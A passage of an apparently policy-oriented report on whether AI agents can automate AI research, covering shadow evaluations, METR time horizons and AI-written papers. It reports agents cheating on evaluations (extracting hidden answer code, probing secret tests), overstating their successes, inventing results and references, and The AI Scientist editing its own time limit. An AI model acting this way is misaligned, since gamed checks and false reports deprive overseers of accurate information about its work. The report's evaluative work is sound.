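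To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. Sol had the opposite problem and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the budget trying out hypotheses before it began to test its best candidate at a larger scale, and then had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

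Sol improved on Opus 4.8 in one important way, by finding a dataset in which real-world conditions had changed. It also recorded its hypotheses before testing them and reported a negative finding honestly. But its experiments were again too small to settle the question, and Kirgis and colleagues concluded that Sol had made no new contribution.

### What two rejected papers can show

This evidence comes from only two questions and five runs, and two of those runs were early pilots in which Opus 4.8 ran without extended reasoning. The agents might have done better on other questions, especially ones that needed less originality. However, the same faults recurred in every run: poor judgement about which ideas were good, too little testing, and conclusions stronger than the evidence supported. Testers found similar faults in Mythos Preview.

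The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. This may have affected the marks. In a side comment, the Personas grader, David Africa, said the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Such a comparison could lower the marks of an agent that found a different but equally good approach. But Africa's main objections don't depend on preferring the original study. They were that the agent picked its five traits by hand and measured them by counting words typical of the text it had trained the model on. Someone new to the topic could object to this, as the AI reviewers did.

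Some members of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway AI progress will come soon. They disclose this and have released logs and reviews so that others can check their interpretation. A replication by a team that expects the opposite would be a better check.

A more basic problem is that no person tried to answer either question in six days. The original authors took months, so the rejections, unlike the early RE-Bench results, don't show that agents do worse than people given the same time. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults, since the agents left money unspent and the graders complained about bad choices rather than too few experiments. Their argument is fairly convincing for the TabPFN agent, which had settled on its conclusion by the end of the first day.

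A NeurIPS paper is less clearly the right standard for internal work, because conference reviewers look for something new, while researchers in a laboratory often need to know only whether to change a setting. Reviewers would not accept the data-mixture trial at NeurIPS, however useful the answer was. The agents also had to submit a paper, even if the most sensible conclusion was that they had learned nothing. In a laboratory, a short note advising colleagues to drop an idea can be a good outcome.

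These points suggest that shadow evaluations understate how ready agents are for routine experiments. But the agents' faults would cause trouble in routine experiments too. An agent that rejects a data mixture after one small test, or treats a failed attempt as proof that nothing can work, will give researchers bad advice.

### Choosing between research proposals

In all of these tests, people chose the question. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether a model can tell a promising AI safety proposal from a weak one, which is closer to the first step of the experiment cycle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 of the proposals, from questions that had motivated, or might have motivated, real proposals in a research fellowship at Anthropic. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then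 revised their scores.

The finished test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident. The model must pick the proposal that researcher preferred. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussions. They agreed 77% of the time.

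Anthropic's Fable 5 came first among 19 models, with 60% accuracy. None of the others was clearly better than chance. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 may have been lucky. But its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more effort, and it rose by a similar amount when the model scored one proposal at a time, which is harder to attribute to luck.

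The lowest score Baig and colleagues recorded was about 41%. Models' large gains in programming and mathematics do not seem to have carried over to this test.

How much this matters depends on how far one trusts the researchers' preferences, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Before the discussions, and without filtering for confidence, researchers agreed about proposals for the same question only 53% of the time. The 77% applies only to pairs for which one researcher had a strong and confident preference. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The commenter made the same complaint about the models, which reasoned only briefly and could not search the web.

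Some of the models' errors also look fixable. The models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places. They gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question shown with it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs written for the same question. The sample is small, but a laboratory could easily try the same change.

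*TASTE* weakens a suggestion by Kirgis and colleagues that AI reviewers might provide the feedback needed to train better research agents. They based it on the shadow evaluations, in which the AI reviewers kept rejecting poor drafts. But they note that they had no good paper to test the reviewers on, so the reviewers may simply reject everything. Models that can barely choose the better of two proposals may not be ready to supply that feedback.

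Two studies from November measured the choice of ideas in other ways. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This is an imperfect measure of quality, since a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that in political economy, the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

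Hall and Myers's distinction between designing a study and choosing its question fits the results on AI research reasonably well. Given a fixed problem and a way to score results, the best models can now choose experiments at least as well as experts. There is no comparable evidence that they can choose which problem is worth the computing power.

### Newer models and restricted versions

The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are both out of date, and nobody has published a repeat with the models that lead in December 2026. *TasteVal* gives some reason to expect newer models to do better, because a multiplier that doubles every three months would rise fourfold in six. The improvement would probably help most with the agents' poor choice of data and underpowered experiments. *TASTE* gives less reason to expect improvement in judging which research direction is worth pursuing,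 since nearly all the models it tested scored close to chance. Hong's finding that the newest models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee is also a reason to expect less improvement, though that test covered Epoch AI's own work and not the training of frontier models.

Outsiders may also be unable to test the strongest version of a model. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*. Such limits make sense for a public product, but a company's own researchers may work without them. A government that tested only the public version could then wrongly conclude that the laboratory's own agents were not yet able to carry out the whole research cycle.

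A shadow evaluation inside a laboratory would avoid this problem. Laboratories have many finished but unpublished experiments. An auditor could pick some at random and give the company's unrestricted agent the original question, the codebase as it stood at the time and the same allowance of chips. Researchers who knew the subject could then grade the agent's report and the original without being told which was which. The auditor would need to choose the experiments, because the company could favour those with a clear score.

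## Task time horizons and the length of an experiment cycle

If an auditor picked a laboratory's past experiments at random, some would have taken a researcher two days and others two months. How long a task takes a person is a fairly good guide to whether an agent can do it. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses this relationship to estimate the length of task an agent can complete half the time. In November 2026 the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours, longer than the 20 hours of human labour in the hypothetical data-mixture cycle. An agent still might not complete such a cycle half the time, because METR's tasks have clearer goals than a laboratory's experiments and METR bases their lengths on how long they take someone new to the project.

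### How METR computes a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a particular kind of program. A programmer takes 56 minutes to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script that does it. The longest tasks take around 30 hours.

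METR gets from these tasks to a horizon in four steps:

1. Skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.
2. An agent attempts each task several times (six in METR's current procedure), and each run counts as a success or a failure.
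3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and the fit supplies h and β.
4. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p reaches 0.8.

In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. If that ratio still holds, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 5.4 hours. It would succeed on about 56% of 20-hour tasks, 42% of 40-hour tasks and 17% of 167-hour tasks.

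These percentages are averages over widely varying tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A laboratory could learn which kinds of experiment its agents reliably complete and hand those over long before the average success rate was high.

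When agents succeed, they also usually finish several times faster than a person would, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 27 hours.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled every 212 days (about seven months) since 2019. Extending that trend, they estimated that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Progress since 2024 looked faster, but they had too few models to be sure.

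In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues confirmed the faster pace, reporting horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate models would reach 167 hours around September 2027, about two years before the 2025 study's central estimate of late 2029.

Forecasters rely heavily on this trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

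### Placing an experiment cycle on the trend

Only the hours that a person works should count towards the length of a cycle. The 30 hours that the data-mixture team spent waiting for chips and colleagues don't make the task any harder. Similarly, a project that takes a month, or 167 working hours, may involve only a week of work while training runs fill the rest, which would make it a 40-hour task.

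A time horizon of 27 hours must double log₂(L/27) times to reach L hours. A 40-hour cycle is 0.57 of a doubling away, or about two months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table shows the same calculation for longer tasks, for 80% success, and for the slower pace that Kwa and colleagues measured in 2025.

| Human labour in the task | Months away, 50% success | Months away, 80% success | Months away, 50% success, at the 2025 pace |
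|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 167 hours | 9.5 | 18 | 18 |
| 500 hours | 15 | 24 | 29 |

Requiring 80% success adds more than eight months to the time in every row, because closing a fivefold gap takes 2.3 doublings. The pace of doubling matters more for longer tasks. At the 2025 rate, a 500-hour project is more than a year further away.

The result also depends on whose hours are counted in the first column. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own codebase, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the codebase's maintainers, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. If the same ratio applied to the whole data-mixture cycle, its 20 hours would become 100 to 360 hours for a newcomer. Agents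 would then reach the cycle in 7 to 13 months, whereas at 20 hours it is already within their horizon. This probably overstates the delay, since only eight of the 20 hours went on code, and a laboratory can give its agents documentation or train them on its codebase. The correction is large, however, and it rests on only five coding problems.

Some long projects are easier than a single task of the same length. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A 500-hour project of 25 loosely connected data-mixture trials would be closer to 25 tasks of 20 hours, plus the work of deciding what each result means for the next trial.

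All of these dates extend a trend in test results and are not forecasts of when agents will automate research. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper that extends METR's trend to tasks of up to 2,000 hours, similarly describes its own dates as extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace software products. The trend could slow if training models to act as agents gave only a one-time boost, or if the supply of chips grew more slowly. It could also speed up. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time to a one-month horizon. They also point out that an AI able to do every task an expert can, whatever its length, would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

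### When every step has to work

Suppose a 160-hour project has four 40-hour parts, each dependent on the one before, and an agent has a 40-hour horizon, meaning a 50% chance of completing each part. If success on each part is independent and nobody repairs a failure, the agent completes the project about 6% of the time. The fitted curve gives 23% for a single 160-hour task.

One reason for the difference is that agents can repair some of their own mistakes during a run, and the horizon reflects these repairs, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An agent that completes the first part of a project is probably working on a project that suits it, so its chances of completing the second part are better than even.

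For an even chance of completing all four parts without repair, the agent would have to succeed on each part 84% of the time. On the same curve, that requires a time horizon of about 276 hours, which the trend would reach in 12 months, compared with just over nine months for a single 160-hour task.

Researchers disagree about which picture is more accurate. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's chance of failing might be the same in every hour of a task, which gives the 6%. Later analyses seemed to show the failure rate falling as a task goes on, and Ord changed his mind. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a horizon curve like METR's can't settle the question. If some tasks are easy and others hard, most successes on long tasks will come from the easy ones, so the average failure rate will seem to fall with length even if the rate within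 each task is constant.

Running the same task several times provides some of the missing information. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter when an agent had to succeed in all four of four runs. That would cut a 27-hour horizon to between 11 and 12 hours, a loss of about four and a half months of progress. However, this test measures whether an agent can repeat a success, not whether it can complete a chain of dependent steps.

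Zhao also tested whether steps get harder when they belong to a longer task. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. This suggests that estimating success on a long task by multiplying success rates from short tasks could be too optimistic. However, the largest part of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read, so the effect may have more to do with prompt length than with project length.

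### Tidy tasks and messy research

A computer could score every task in the 2025 study. To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues checked the longer tasks for 16 features of messy real-world work, such as unclear feedback, limited resources and a need to coordinate with others. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each extra feature lowered success by about 8%.

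In response to the objection, METR reports that success rose about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. If so, messiness shortens a time horizon without slowing its growth. This is good evidence for tasks with up to eight messy features, but it doesn't cover research, which has more. Epoch AI has also found faster progress on several measures, but warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

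Data from inside companies suggest that AI models' time horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities to estimate the METR horizons of models that OpenAI and Google use internally. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's own data on real work and 41 times as long as in Google's. For OpenAI, that is roughly 12 minutes on real work, against more than six hours on the METR scale.

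If the companies count the hours of their own experienced staff, the 5-to-18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers could explain a good part of this difference. Failure rates on real work can also include requests that nobody could have fulfilled, whereas METR checked that a person could do every task in its 2025 study. Naam's METR figures are also converted from another index, not measured directly. Even so, the factor to be explained is very large. A 33-fold correction is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace.

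### Few tasks at the top of the range

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite took eight hours or longer, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from a newer set with longer tasks, so that warning doesn't apply to it directly. But it is hard to measure reliably how long people take to complete tasks of this length.

Human times were a weakness of the January suite too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempted each task, and that METR relied on an expert's figure for 29% of tasks. The recorded times also leave out people who failed and might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler calculated that accounting for failed attempts would raise models' horizons by 28–47%.

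METR responds that it trusts the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. If a set of tasks is easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the doubling time hardly changes. This reply works as long as the tasks stay the same, but METR changed them twice in 2026. Before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, then decided within months that this was far too low. On the new, harder tasks, the November figure was close to the original guess.

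Nguyen and Fithian raise a subtler problem with the slope. They used agents' results to estimate how difficult each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But the table above assumes that each doubling beyond 27 hours will take as long as the last, and difficulty could rise more slowly or more quickly with task length in the range that METR has barely tested.

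### Runs in which the model cheats

Cheating can make a measured time horizon unreliable, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that would reveal what the secret tests were checking.

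METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Changing the scoring rule raised the estimated time horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours, an increase that would take more than 16 months at the current pace. The effect is so large because there are few long tasks, and leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of them.

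METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. For a trigger about research, counting cheating as failure seems the right default, because a faked experimental result is worse for a laboratory than no result. This default may still understate what the model could do if it had to solve the task honestly. The result also depends on whether METR catches the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them.

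### Using a horizon in a trigger

In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, which was decent evidence that agents couldn't complete a 20-hour cycle alone. A horizon of 27 hours no longer rules this out, but it doesn't show that they can, because a laboratory's work is much messier than the tasks used to measure horizons. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, using its own access to the model and information from Anthropic. It thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Horizons are therefore better suited to deciding when an inspector should examine a laboratory's real experiments than to replacing that inspection.

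A government that wrote a time horizon into a rule would have to specify the success rate, the set of tasks, how to treat cheating, and how much background knowledge the people timed on the tasks should have. If a model's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, a threshold of 40 hours at 80% success is stricter than one of 167 hours at 50%, because meeting it takes a 50% horizon of 200 hours. The rule would also have to cover unreleased models, because METR publishes horizons only for public models and doesn't measure all of those.

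A threshold based on the pace of progress would avoid some of the uncertainty about levels, but it would be slow to react. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, horizons would grow about tenfold in six months instead of threefold. The difference would probably be clear by then, but the laboratory would have had half a year of much faster progress.

The trend is most useful for working out how early a warning has to come. If a government needs a year to prepare for agents with a 167-hour horizon, it should start when the horizon reaches about 17 hours, which public models have already passed. To have a year to prepare for a 500-hour horizon, it would need to start at about 50 hours, which is three months away at the current pace.

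## Systems that write whole research papers

Time horizons are measured on tasks that people have chosen and defined for the AI. A few groups have built AI systems that choose their own research question, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and write the paper. The best known is The AI Scientist, by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university researchers. In 2025 one of its papers scored well enough in peer review to get into a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

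The result shows that an AI system can complete a small-scale experiment cycle. It is much weaker evidence that one could do a frontier laboratory's research, partly because reviewers judge a paper mainly by its text. Researchers who checked the experiments behind AI-written papers in 2026 often found invented numbers or experiments too small to support the conclusions.

### How The AI Scientist works

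The AI Scientist is a scaffold around models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe two forms of it. In the template form, a person supplies a small working program, for example one that trains a tiny language model on Shakespeare, and the system looks for ways to change it. In the template-free form, the system gets a broad topic and writes its own code. Both forms go through four phases:

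1. The system builds up a list of ideas, each with a hypothesis and an experimental plan. It searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
2. It writes the code, runs the experiments and takes notes on the results.
3. It writes the paper from its notes and plots, section by section, and looks for earlier work to cite.
4. An automated reviewer scores the finished paper.

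The two forms differ most in how they run experiments. With a template, the system plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, for at most two hours each. If one crashes, the system gets up to four attempts to fix the code.

Without a template, the system uses a tree search to follow several lines of work at once. Each point in the tree is one experiment, with its code, results and plots. The system repeatedly picks a few experiments and makes a new version of each, repairing those that crashed and trying to improve those that worked. A language model judges which working versions look most promising. In one run, the first experiment tested whether a network would rely less on misleading colours if some of its weights changed more slowly during training. In later versions, the system repaired a crash, adjusted how much to slow those weights, and tried the method on photographs of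 faces and birds.

The search has four stages: getting a basic version to run, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. A language model picks the best experiment from each stage, and the next stage starts from that experiment. Each experiment can run for at most an hour, and a whole paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

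### How good the automated reviewer is

The automated reviewer is OpenAI's o4-mini model, which follows the reviewing guidelines of the NeurIPS conference. It writes five reviews of a paper, combines them and decides whether to accept the paper. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with those of the ICLR conference. On papers from 2025, too recent for their outcomes to be in the model's training data, its balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of ICLR-accepted papers that the model accepts and the share of ICLR-rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing gives about 50%.

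People did no better. In a 2021 experiment, two separate NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, and one committee's decisions matched the other's with a balanced accuracy of 66%. But the people and the model made opposite kinds of error:

| | Automated reviewer (ICLR 2025) | Second human committee (NeurIPS 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 17% | 52% |

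The automated reviewer would have accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. The comparison is rough, since the two conferences received different papers. The reviewer's leniency seems adjustable. In a test described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, a longer version of the same paper, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) told the reviewer to reject when unsure. It then accepted 18% of the rejected papers instead of 45%, but rejected 41% of the accepted ones instead of 15%.

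### The workshop trial

The team submitted three papers written by the template-free system to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop on deep learning ideas that fail in practice. The workshop's organisers and the conference's leaders had agreed to the trial. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three papers after the review, because the field had no rules yet for publishing such work.

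The three papers were the survivors of a much larger set:

| Submitted paper | Ideas generated | Attempts at the experiments | Finished write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping networks to generalise | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Effects of wrong labels in training data | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

People selected what went forward at every stage. They kept ideas that suited the workshop and that current models could realistically carry out. They then dropped experiments whose code failed or did not match the hypothesis, and write-ups with faults such as broken citations or missing figures. For the pest paper, they also picked suitable datasets and steered the system towards practical subjects. Nobody edited the papers. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, but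 also many worse ones, at a higher total cost.

The paper on generalisation received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it. The other two papers were not good enough to be accepted. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances. The AI Scientist produced one paper likely to be accepted, even after people had picked its best work. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

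The successful paper reported that a penalty meant to help a network handle unseen arithmetic expressions brought no improvement, a negative result that suited the workshop. The team examined the code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. The test could therefore hardly measure how well the network handled unseen expressions, so the negative result means little.

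The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to, and the reviewer who gave it a 7 described the wrong part. The overlap was visible only in the code, and neither of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues reprint mentions it.

### Other papers and new venues

Two other companies submitted AI-generated papers to ICLR workshops at about the same time. According to Yamada and colleagues, whose own system competes with both, people did more of the work in each case. For Carl, a system by Autoscience, people wrote the related work section and edited others, and the papers went to a track for very short submissions, which had lower standards. For Zochi, by Intology, people steered the experiments and made the figures. Intology later announced that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a Zochi paper for its main proceedings. The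 standard for acceptance there is much higher than at a workshop, but Intology describes Zochi's process as a collaboration between people and AI, so the acceptance does not clearly show what the system can do alone.

More such papers will probably be accepted, because organisers have begun creating venues for them. A workshop at NeurIPS (2026) has a separate track for papers led by AI, paired with a trial of AI reviewing. AI agents run the entire review process at another new conference. An acceptance from AI reviewers will be worth little unless somebody also checks the experiments.

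### What checkers found behind the text

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared reviews based on the text alone with reviews based on the text, code and logs. They gave three ordinary programming agents a short set of guidelines and a topic, such as computer vision or operating systems. The agents then chose a question, ran the experiments and wrote the paper. Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 topics, which produced 117 papers at an average cost of about $9.

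An AI reviewer that saw only the text gave the papers by Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as a typical human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42). However, this reviewer could barely tell good papers from bad. It gave accepted ICLR papers 5.59 on average and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, whereas the gap in human reviewers' scores for the same papers was 1.52.

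When AI reviewers could also inspect the agents' files, the average scores fell by between 0.4 and 0.9 points. Zhang and colleagues then checked every paper against its files themselves:

| Share of papers with the fault | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that do not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
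| Experiments too small for the question | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing or changed | 18% | 21% | 33% |

They judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference. But the wide differences between agents suggest that automated research does not have to produce invented results. Codex rarely made anything up. Its main weakness was caution. It often presented its work as a pilot study and ran too few experiments to settle the question.

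Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026), in *MLReplicate*, found a similar gap between AI and human reviewers. They gave six paper-writing systems summaries of eight prize-winning papers from 2025. The 48 runs produced 45 manuscripts, eight of them too short to review. An AI-run conference review accepted ten of the other 37. Three human experts then read each of those ten and mostly recommended rejection. They flagged invented or unsupported claims in 59% of their assessments.

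One of the six systems, CycleResearcher, only writes text, so any experimental results in its papers had no experiment behind them. It still had the lowest rate of flagged claims, at 33%, which suggests that critical human readers also miss a lot when they judge the text alone.

*MLReplicate* is a poor guide to what AI systems can do now, because most of the systems ran on old models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. Its human reviewers also knew that every paper came from an AI system, which may have made them harsher. Two of the eight original papers argued for a position instead of reporting experiments.

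### Plans that the experiments do not carry out

Newer models still do better at planning research than at carrying it out. In *ResearchFlow-Eval*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) took a published study on decoding movement from brain recordings and listed ten claims for a system to establish, each with a criterion for success. One claim required the system's decoder to beat every older method on all three subjects. Nine systems each had up to 72 hours and one chip to review the literature, plan and run the experiments, and write the paper. AI judges checked each step against the evidence.

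The systems averaged 60.9 out of 100 for design and planning but 42.2 for running the experiments. In the first round, they met the criteria for only 14 of the 90 required claims (ten for each of the nine systems). A second, stricter judge counted five.

The agents overstated their success. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the test, reported success on eight of its ten claims but had met the criteria for only four. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported eight successes but had met the criteria for only three. It achieved those three within about 16 minutes of starting its experiments, and the five other successes it reported over the next hour or so did not meet their criteria. If a laboratory relied on reports like these, about half of its supposed findings would lack the evidence they needed.

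Some of the agents' trouble with experiments comes from poor planning. When Jiang and colleagues gave three of the agents the original study's plans to use instead of their own, scores for running the experiments rose by 19 to 31 points. The agents can therefore do more of the experimental work than they do in full runs, if a person or a better planner sets it up.

These results come from only two studies, and the scoring may undervalue good approaches that differ from the original authors'. On the second study, the systems met 25 of 88 claims.

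Outsiders often can't check such systems. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined what the makers of 24 research systems had made public. They found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random starting points or logs needed to repeat a run, and only 38% described any check that the findings were new.

Nine of the systems ran in a closed loop, feeding results back into further experiments. Only one, a materials-science system from before the era of language models, had an outside check on its results built into the loop. The survey measures what the makers disclosed, so it doesn't show that the other systems' results were wrong. Its two coders also agreed less often about autonomy and novelty than about released files. Colleagues inside a laboratory could look at the logs whenever they wanted, but a government inspector would need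 a right to see them.

### Why acceptance is weak evidence about a frontier laboratory

The experiments in the workshop trial were very small, and each ran for an hour at most. The successful paper used a small network of an old type on made-up arithmetic problems. The trial did not test whether the system could work in a large private codebase, manage a long training run, or tell whether a gain on a small model would last on a large one.

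The AI Scientist could also work on whatever topics were easy. Its makers chose from 161 ideas and kept ones that models could handle. A researcher who needs to know whether more computer code in the training data improves reasoning can't switch to a study of crop pests when the experiment proves difficult. The workshop made the task easier still by welcoming negative results, since a failed idea could become a paper just as a successful one could.

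Selection matters more in a laboratory, which has to act on whatever its agents report, than at a conference, where reviewers see only the papers that people submit. If three write-ups in 37 are worth reading, somebody has to find them, and that takes some of the judgement the system was supposed to replace.

The biggest difference is in the consequences of a mistake, which are minor for a flawed workshop paper. But if the extra code in the data-mixture trial had accidentally included the answers to the reasoning test, the gain of 0.7 points would be meaningless, and the team might still use a hundred times the computing power to follow it up.

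The AI Scientist has made errors of this kind. Some of its language models achieved impressive scores because its code gave them access to the text they were supposed to predict. In another paper, it described a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower scores were better on that measure. When experiments ran over the time limit, it sometimes tried to edit the limit instead of making the code faster.

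A rejection is also weak evidence, as it was in the shadow evaluations, because a system could write a paper that a conference rejects and still be useful for routine experiments.

### The case for taking these systems seriously

The AI Scientist covers the whole research cycle, including choosing the question, and people did not change its ideas, code or text. Some of its ideas were good. A human team later published a better-executed study of an idea very similar to one of them in a physics journal. Lu and colleagues add that machine-learning systems that begin to work, even with obvious flaws, often improve a great deal within a few years. Better models tend to fix faults such as broken citations and crashing code.

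Evidence suggests that these systems are improving. Lu and colleagues found that papers by The AI Scientist scored higher when the underlying model was newer, though the scores came from their lenient reviewer. *ResearchFlow-Eval* is more convincing because its judges looked at the experiments. In the same Codex scaffold, GPT-5.5 averaged 45.0 overall, GPT-5.6 Sol 63.4 and GPT-6 Astra 70.6. The average score for running the experiments rose from about 40 with GPT-5.5 to 66 with Astra.

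The four systems that added research tools or a special research workflow to GPT-5.5 scored no higher than plain Codex with the same model. If that holds more widely, a company could get a better automated researcher from its next general model without a special project, and a government that watched only for dedicated research systems would miss it.

The evidence on computing power is mixed. Papers by The AI Scientist scored higher when its tree search included more experiments, but Zhang and colleagues saw no consistent improvement when they gave Codex faster chips. The results probably differ because more computing power helps only if the scaffold makes the agent use it. In the first round of *ResearchFlow-Eval*, four of the nine systems stopped in less than an hour, with 71 hours left.

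The most ambitious recent claim comes from a team at Google. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a problem from a human expert and does everything else, including answering objections from simulated reviewers. The team reports that the system beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems from recent papers. The AI reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested gave it 5.7 out of 10, slightly above the average for accepted conference papers. But that reviewer also gave rejected papers 5.34, so the score is weak evidence of quality.

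The team's audit is more informative. The team reran the code to confirm the reported numbers, compared the described methods with the code, and found no invented references among 1,814. Errors of these kinds spoiled many of the 117 papers a few months earlier, so the progress looks real. But the team audited its own system, and each problem came from a published paper with a result to beat. Agents already do well on that kind of goal. An outside audit of the system's work on unpublished questions would be more useful to a government than another conference acceptance.

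## How much human help an autonomous run may contain

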